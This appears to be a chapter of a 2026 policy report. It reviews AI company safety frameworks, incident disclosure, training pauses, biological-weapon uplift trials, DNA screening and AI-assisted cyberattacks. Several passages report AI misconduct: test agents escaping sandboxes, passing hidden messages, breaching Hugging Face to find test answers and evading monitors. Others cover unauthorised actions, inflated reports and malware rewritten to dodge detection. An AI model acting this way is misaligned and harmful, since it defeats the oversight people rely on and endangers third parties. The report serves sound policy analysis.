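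The most recent general assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- on its plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans.

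The grades are opinions, and the institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Several of the reviewers have also warned about AI for years, and a different panel might have given every company a B. The ranking is harder to dismiss, because the same reviewers applied the same standards to all nine companies and found large differences. In an unregulated market, the careful companies cannot make the careless ones match their standards, and someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

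### How the promises have changed

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic's change, in February 2026, is the best documented because the company explained it at length.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't call the risk low, but those results weren't enough to show that it was high. Second, the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, a single company might not be able to achieve the protections needed for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

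The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's simpler explanation, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

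Some of these reasons are good. A promise that a company can't keep is not worth much, and admitting this openly is better than quietly redefining the threshold. But the executive's explanation is also the economic argument almost word for word, and Anthropic came first in both the ranking of frameworks and the safety index. If competition can loosen Anthropic's commitments, it can probably loosen other companies' commitments too.

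Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured this kind of change in *Silent Revision* by tracing individual commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the meaningful changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For instance, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds had referred to AI that substantially speeds up research compared with 2020–2024, for example by doubling the pace. The new version refers only to "historical rates", which makes it much less clear when a model has crossed the threshold, although the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

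The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that were entirely new. If those count as improvements, a little under half of all the changes weakened the frameworks. But adding a promise to publish a report doesn't make up for deleting a promise to pause, and a simple count gives them equal weight.

Zhu also found that where a company had published an explanation of its revisions, someone who read only that explanation would have missed 64% of the meaningful changes, or 30% on a more generous interpretation. Companies were more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%). Claude models did much of the sorting under Zhu's direction, and no second person checked the results independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu doesn't accuse the companies of hiding anything, since the people who write the announcements may simply be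 proudest of what they added. Whatever the reason, the omissions make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its word.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain how well these frameworks work. It notes that outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, partly because there are no standard external audits.

### What companies noticed, and when they told others

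The incidents of 2026 are a more direct test because they show what companies did when something went wrong. The best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a long and unflattering account published on 26 August, describes what the company's staff knew and when.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had set up the tests to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. During training runs in May, agents found a way around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages on a shared server. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI's security staff repaired it, but the managers in charge did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. The tests resumed, and within days the agents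 had regained access to the internet. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to their test questions.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and went public on 21 July. The company disclosed quickly once it understood what had happened, but it reached that understanding almost eight weeks after the first warning. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had been able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

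OpenAI already had automated monitors that could have caught the agents. The monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. When it later tried its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

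There was a good reason to remove some safeguards during the tests, since testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack anything. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can be done without interfering with the model. Monitoring does use expensive computing power, and OpenAI has since promised to devote much more computing power to it. The company protected the products its customers pay for better than it protected an outsider from its internal experiments, as the economic argument predicts. One would also expect this from a busy company that didn't foresee the problem, and the published account doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the two explanations.

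OpenAI let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour, and they published their own report on the same day. This went further than the usual company statement, but Forlini (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

Other incidents took longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay may have come from slow detection rather than reluctance to report. Hugging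 Face had noticed its intruder and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew who was responsible, but when the victim doesn't notice, as in Australia, disclosure depends on the company that caused the harm.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic published reports on its own models' escapes from tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case. Companies shouldn't be ranked by the number of cases they report, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. Punishing companies for what they disclose would encourage them not to look. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem by making it risky to stay silent.

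These incidents all involved loss of control, so they bear only indirectly on Gates's main fear. OpenAI's products for customers had stronger protections than its internal tests. The company found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same kind of test. OpenAI would therefore not necessarily take eight weeks to notice a customer planning an attack. But the incidents show that a company can have an effective safeguard and not use it everywhere it is needed, and no outsider would have known this beforehand.

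### The pauses

The best evidence against the economic argument is that companies have stopped work at their own expense. In addition to OpenAI's two-week halt in August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, was still on hold at the end of that month. By late September the company had paused training again. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths': Bill Gates warns about AI in the wrong hands*, reported that Anthropic temporarily halted the training of some unreleased models after one of its models took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. In April Anthropic had also restricted access to its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks.

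Most of these decisions followed an incident or the discovery of a specific danger. The company's reputation was already at risk, so even a firm that cared only about money might have paused. Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain by financial self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

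The six-week delay may well be costly for Anthropic, but it probably makes little difference to the world while rival companies keep training their models. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

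Amodei's essay also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from speeding up the development of their successors beyond what people can follow. Anthropic itself committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is larger than that of the training delay because the wait applies again with each new model. It is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

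All these estimates depend on a model of how quickly AI will accelerate AI research, and nobody has been able to test such a model properly. Even if the estimates are several times too low, Anthropic's delay would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

The gap between the 14 days Anthropic accepted and the 60 days or more it recommended suggests that it will accept some of the burden alone but wants its rivals to be bound before it accepts the rest. Amodei therefore called for legislation in the same essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies and a speed limit on automated AI research. Amodei and Gates want much the same thing from legislation, and Amodei would have to obey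 the resulting law.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

If every company would prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like a cartel agreement. Customers who win an antitrust case can claim three times their losses.

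Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. A court might be more lenient towards an agreement on safety testing than towards a ban on price competition, but an agreement to delay products is closer to the kind of restriction that judges distrust.

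On 18 September 2026, a few days after Amodei and Altman had called for slower development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

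The subscribers will find it difficult to show that the companies coordinated, because several executives expressing the same opinion in public is not in itself an agreement. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation long before it is decided. A cautious lawyer might now advise a chief executive not to discuss training schedules with a rival at all, even if both believe their next models could be dangerous.

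Anthropic's six-week delay avoids the problem because the company made the decision alone. A law that required every company to slow down would avoid it too, since each would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal with its competitors. A less drastic option is for regulators to issue guidance on what companies may do together. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) welcomed such guidance but opposed a formal exemption. Guidance could make it easier for companies to share test results or warn each other about a dangerous flaw. It would offer less protection for an agreement to delay new models, because it doesn't bind the courts or stop customers from suing.

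## Experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Two days after the *Meet the Press* broadcast, Gates told Ezra Klein that AI's ability to help a bioterrorist "kill hundreds of millions" already "exists today". Osmonbekov, who reported the remark, says Gates also thinks small groups can now use AI to make a pathogen "worse than smallpox", which used to take the resources of a state. Researchers can only forecast how many people an engineered disease would kill, but they can measure how much an AI model helps someone with the work of making one. They have published about a dozen attempts to measure this since 2024.

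### The steps of an attack

An attacker has to learn about a dangerous pathogen, plan the attack, get materials and equipment, produce the pathogen in a laboratory, and release it so that it infects people. Failure at any of these steps usually ends the attempt or makes it far less deadly. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, but released it so clumsily on the Tokyo subway that it killed only 14 people. The cult's original plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but someone with a biological weapon would face the same kind of problem in releasing it.

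An attacker has to get through every step, so the overall chance of success is the chances at each step multiplied together. If, to use invented numbers, a beginner has a 1 in 50 chance of completing the laboratory work and an even chance at every other step, the whole attempt has a 1 in 800 chance of success. An AI model that made the beginner's knowledge and planning perfect would quadruple that to 1 in 200, but nearly every attempt would still fail in the laboratory. If the model also raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 1 in 5, one attempt in 20 would succeed.

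Written tests measure knowledge. In a planning trial, participants write an attack plan and experts mark it. This covers planning and, on paper only, the materials and the release. Laboratory trials measure practical skill, using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. No ethical experiment can test a real release, and none of the trials has followed a person through all five steps.

### How an uplift trial works

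*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Researchers measure it much as doctors measure a drug's effect, by randomly assigning people to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. If people chose for themselves, the most skilled might all choose the AI, and the researchers would mistake their skill for the model's help. The control group gets the internet because an attacker without AI would have it too.

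Everyone then attempts the same task, and graders mark the results without knowing who used AI. This is called blind scoring, and it is done so that graders who expect AI to help don't mark its users more generously.

The researchers also have to work out how much of the difference could be luck. Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed with AI and 2 of 20 succeed without it. AI seems to have doubled the success rate, but the difference could be two lucky people. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Here, the interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from about 0.4, which would mean that AI more than halves the success rate, to nearly 10. It includes 1, meaning no effect, so the trial hasn't shown that AI helps, but a large benefit is still possible.

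### The trials of 2024

RAND, an American research institute, published one of the first trials in 2024. Fifteen small teams played the part of attackers and wrote plans, some using a chatbot and the web and others using only the web. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, lists a p-value of 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 64% of the time. The chatbots also refused some requests, so the results reflected both the models' knowledge and their refusals.

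OpenAI ran a larger trial in the same year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These trials were reasonable grounds for calm in 2024. They provide little evidence for or against Gates's claim, because he was talking about the models of September 2026, which are several generations newer than those tested.

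### The written tests of 2025

In spring 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover problems that come up in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed, and many include images. A typical question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true one, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22%.

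OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. The result surprised the researchers, who had written the test to probe knowledge that people normally acquire through years of practice. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without long experience, whereas a language model can.

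The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows that a model would be a good adviser to a virologist, but not that it would give good advice about a weapon or that an untrained person could follow that advice.

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial resembled the threat more closely. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

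These effects are large, but the groups were tiny, and the comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists only the ratios, without testing whether luck could explain them. A plan can also score well despite a mistake that would ruin it. The results still led Anthropic to say that it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, so it switched on its new classifiers that May. The company called this a precaution, since it hadn't shown that the model was dangerous.

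A later trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices on harder questions for longer. It gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% among people with the internet alone and just over 17% among those who could use several AI models. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, a slightly larger ratio than the increase in accuracy. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, so luck is a poor explanation.

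On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28% and experts without it scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. The novices were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

Almost 90% of the participants with access to AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. That conclusion may be too strong, because the participants were answering test questions about biology that has legitimate uses, and a filter could much more easily recognize a request for help with an attack as harmful.

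### The laboratory trial

By mid-2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. It remained unclear whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them, as one of the researchers explains in a post for METR (2026). Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested this directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far.

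The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no filters to block biological questions. For eight weeks, participants worked in a laboratory four hours a day, without human guidance, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.

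To keep the scoring blind, Hong and colleagues had participants submit their samples under secret codes. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both groups before anybody examined them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish the tasks, but the interval is wide enough that AI could have more than doubled their chances.

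Very few people in either group succeeded, which made the trial much less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion study, discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, outside specialists and people with strong forecasting records also overestimated the rates, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

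The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In that group, 69% learned to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, AI models from mid-2025 most likely helped novices a little.

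### Why written tests and laboratory results differ

In a written test, the model gets a clear question from an expert, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly and judge whether the answer makes sense. Participants in the Active Site trial often couldn't do this. Hong and colleagues report that using the models more didn't make people more successful, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one.

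The trial's chat records suggest that bad advice was a large part of the problem, although many people took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill protects the public even when knowledge is freely available. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, re-examined one of the trial's central tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor technique look like the cause. But the participants' notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

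Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied. The people who chose correctly may have been more capable, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. But a person could choose the right materials using only a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

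This is the best reason to think that the Active Site trial understates what AI can do now, though the evidence is indirect. Better advice would have got more people to the practical work, but nobody knows how many of them would then have succeeded at all three tasks. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would answer that.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience was never much of a defence. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists, it says that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic skills, which people can learn. The Active Site trial is some evidence against this, because 94% of the novices failed despite eight weeks of paid access to a well-equipped laboratory, at four hours a day. A determined attacker might take a year and could have help, but would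 also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

### The models of 2026

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from system cards, the reports companies publish about their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes a trial in which five teams of three non-experts planned a catastrophic biological attack. The teams said the model helped them moderately or a lot at most steps, and least with acquiring and producing the pathogen. All five chose the same type of agent, and close examination found critical gaps in every plan. A team's own opinion of how much a model helped is weak evidence, particularly when its members can't recognise the model's mistakes.

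In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than two and a half times the experts' average. Biology experts who tried to develop attack scenarios with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None thought it matched a world-leading specialist. They found that its initial plans were overoptimistic and that some of its figures for doses and yields were guesses. Participants caught these errors if they knew enough to challenge the model, and otherwise carried them into their plans.

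Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it. The higher threshold is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it, mainly because the model rarely produces original ideas and has poor strategic judgement. In June, the company had described Mythos 5 as close to this higher threshold.

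Gates's remark about a pathogen "worse than smallpox" concerns the higher threshold, and the company's tests don't support it yet. His more general claim, that AI can already help a bioterrorist, has better support. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its rules call for extra safeguards. Neither company has shown that an untrained person could complete an attack.

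These judgements depend on small numbers of people. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, for example, and one of them gave it zero. The system card also reports no outside review of the conclusion that the model stays below the higher threshold. This is the kind of decision Gates doesn't want to leave to companies. OpenAI let the non-profit SecureBio test GPT-5.6 Sol before release, though it could have released the model without this testing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that SecureBio kept control of its methods.

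The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places a new model, Beam, among the best on the written Virology Capabilities Test. But the result excludes the 172 of the test's 279 questions that need images. According to the report, the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

### Trained biologists

It makes sense to study novices if the worry is that AI will let anybody make biological weapons. But a model that can't get a novice through the whole process might still be enough for somebody who already knows most of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. A trained biologist would often catch the kind of errors that defeated people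 in the Active Site trial.

AI does help trained people write better plans. In a trial that Anthropic reported for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks when they planned with the model, compared with 37% when they had only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable, but the participants had hours or days, and a real attacker could go on correcting mistakes for months.

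An exercise with a beneficial aim gives a better idea of how far AI can spread specialist knowledge. For its June system card, Anthropic asked six teams to work out how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Six teams and then five are too few to settle which group is better, but it seems fairly clear that a general microbiologist with a 2026 model can produce a plan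 of nearly specialist quality in a field that isn't their own.

These exercises had no laboratory stage, and the published laboratory trials have concentrated on novices. That is a serious gap, because most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about beginners. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology draws some comfort from this, since so many people already have the skills and biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If very few experts want to commit mass murder, giving experts in general better AI assistance adds few attacks, though it could make the rare attack much worse.

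### Biological design tools

Chatbots mostly recombine what people have already published. *Biological design tools* are AI models, trained on biological data such as proteins and genetic sequences, that scientists use to predict how molecules will behave or to design new ones. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Gates's fear of a disease worse than any natural one depends largely on tools like these. Most biological design tools are open source, and in his January letter Gates wrote of a group using open-source AI to "design" a weapon, as reported in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026).

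MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in its Japanese edition, describes the most famous demonstration of the danger. Researchers changed an AI system for discovering drugs so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it produced 40,000 in six hours. The result is alarming, but the molecules were chemicals rather than pathogens, and they were only computer designs that someone would still have had to make and test. According to the article, quite a few scientists consider present precautions sufficient.

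Until recently these tools were hard for outsiders to use. A writer for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and struggled to make sense of the results. AI agents are removing this difficulty because they can choose a tool, run it and explain the output in plain language. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents will let more novices use design tools and let experts try far more designs. It adds that agents could help people remove the safeguards from these tools or build new tools for harmful purposes.

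General-purpose models are also becoming good at designing genetic sequences. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to work out from a small set of measurements which sequences would perform well, and then propose better ones. Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers among 57 leading people in the field. The company calls this ability necessary but insufficient for designing a dangerous organism. Designing a virus that survives, spreads and kills takes much more than finding a sequence that does well on one measurement.

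Some developers keep their most sensitive tools private. To find out how much protection this gives, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, introduced a test of whether AI agents can recreate a tool from limited public information (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). If they can, keeping the tool private will do less to prevent misuse, and developers may have to be more careful about what they publish.

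Gates also says that designing a drug and designing a weapon can look much the same, which makes these systems hard to police. Anthropic says that beneficial and harmful uses of biology are often difficult to tell apart. For example, scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, from research on snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about venom would have blocked that work. Similarly, vaccine developers and attackers both need to know how a virus enters human cells.

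Companies have to choose how many honest scientists to turn away. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's filter to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been stopping too much harmless work, but kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A cut this large suggests that the original filter mostly blocked innocent people, but it doesn't show how many attackers the new one would miss.

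Another approach is to vet customers instead of filtering their questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its specialised biology model, only to trusted organisations with good security. Vetting handles questions that could help make either drugs or weapons better than any filter can, since a hospital and a terrorist may ask the same question. Its weakness is that a trained insider would pass the check.

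### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who gets advice from a model still needs physical DNA to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification. In *DNA-synthesis screening*, the company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and, if it finds a match, checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

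In 2017 scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a virus related to smallpox but harmless to people, from DNA they had bought for about $100,000. They meant no harm, but their experiment concerns biosecurity experts because it showed that a laboratory could recreate a virus of this family without ever having a sample of it.

Unlike the safeguards inside AI models, screening DNA orders works regardless of which model the customer used. A company that makes DNA can refuse a dangerous order from somebody who planned it with a downloaded model, whose conversations no developer can see. Screening doesn't stop a person who already has access to a pathogen at work, and it depends on recognising the sequence as dangerous, which is harder if the sequence is new.

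Developers have therefore begun to check whether their models could help people defeat screening. Using SecureBio's test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic has little confidence in the test, because a design can pass and still not work biologically, and plans to stop using it. The result suggests that current models are unreliable at this task, but it would be unwise to assume they will stay that way.

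The larger weakness in the United States is legal. In 2023 President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. Trump rescinded that order before the requirement took effect and called for a new framework that would also have covered privately funded researchers, but the deadline passed without one. When Transformer examined the rules in early 2026, no one in the country was legally required to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had just introduced a bill to require it.

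## Cyberattacks and other misuse recorded so far

Most of the evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from experiments, because no public record shows anyone using AI to make a working one. For cyberattacks, there are records of real cases. AI companies report on customers they have caught breaking into other people's computers, and governments publish warnings about attacks in progress. Gates's warning covers both cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so these records can be used to check part of it.

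### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group of customers was using Claude to spy on other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it got into a handful of them. The report describes the theft of internal data and account details, but no disruption to services.

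Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a way in and testing it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The percentage can mislead because it measures labour, and people made the most important decisions in those few minutes, choosing whom to attack, whether to go ahead and what to steal. AI saved a well-funded group a great deal of work, but it did not give a beginner the abilities of a spy agency.

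The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Security firms do ask for this kind of help, so, as in biology, a harmful request could pass for an honest one. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so persistent. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. Defenders of self-regulation can fairly point out that Anthropic caught the group although no law required it to look, but the group had already broken in by then.

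Claude was also unreliable. It overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The cases of 2026

That obstacle seems to have shrunk within a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack themselves.

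The most serious case of espionage involved a group whose behaviour matches that of Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group used AI agents to watch for signs that security products had detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until those products no longer recognised it. This took away the time defenders normally gain when they learn to spot an attacker's tools.

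Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, used Claude on a larger scale. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and gained access to an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One member broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Some break-ins took two or three hours.

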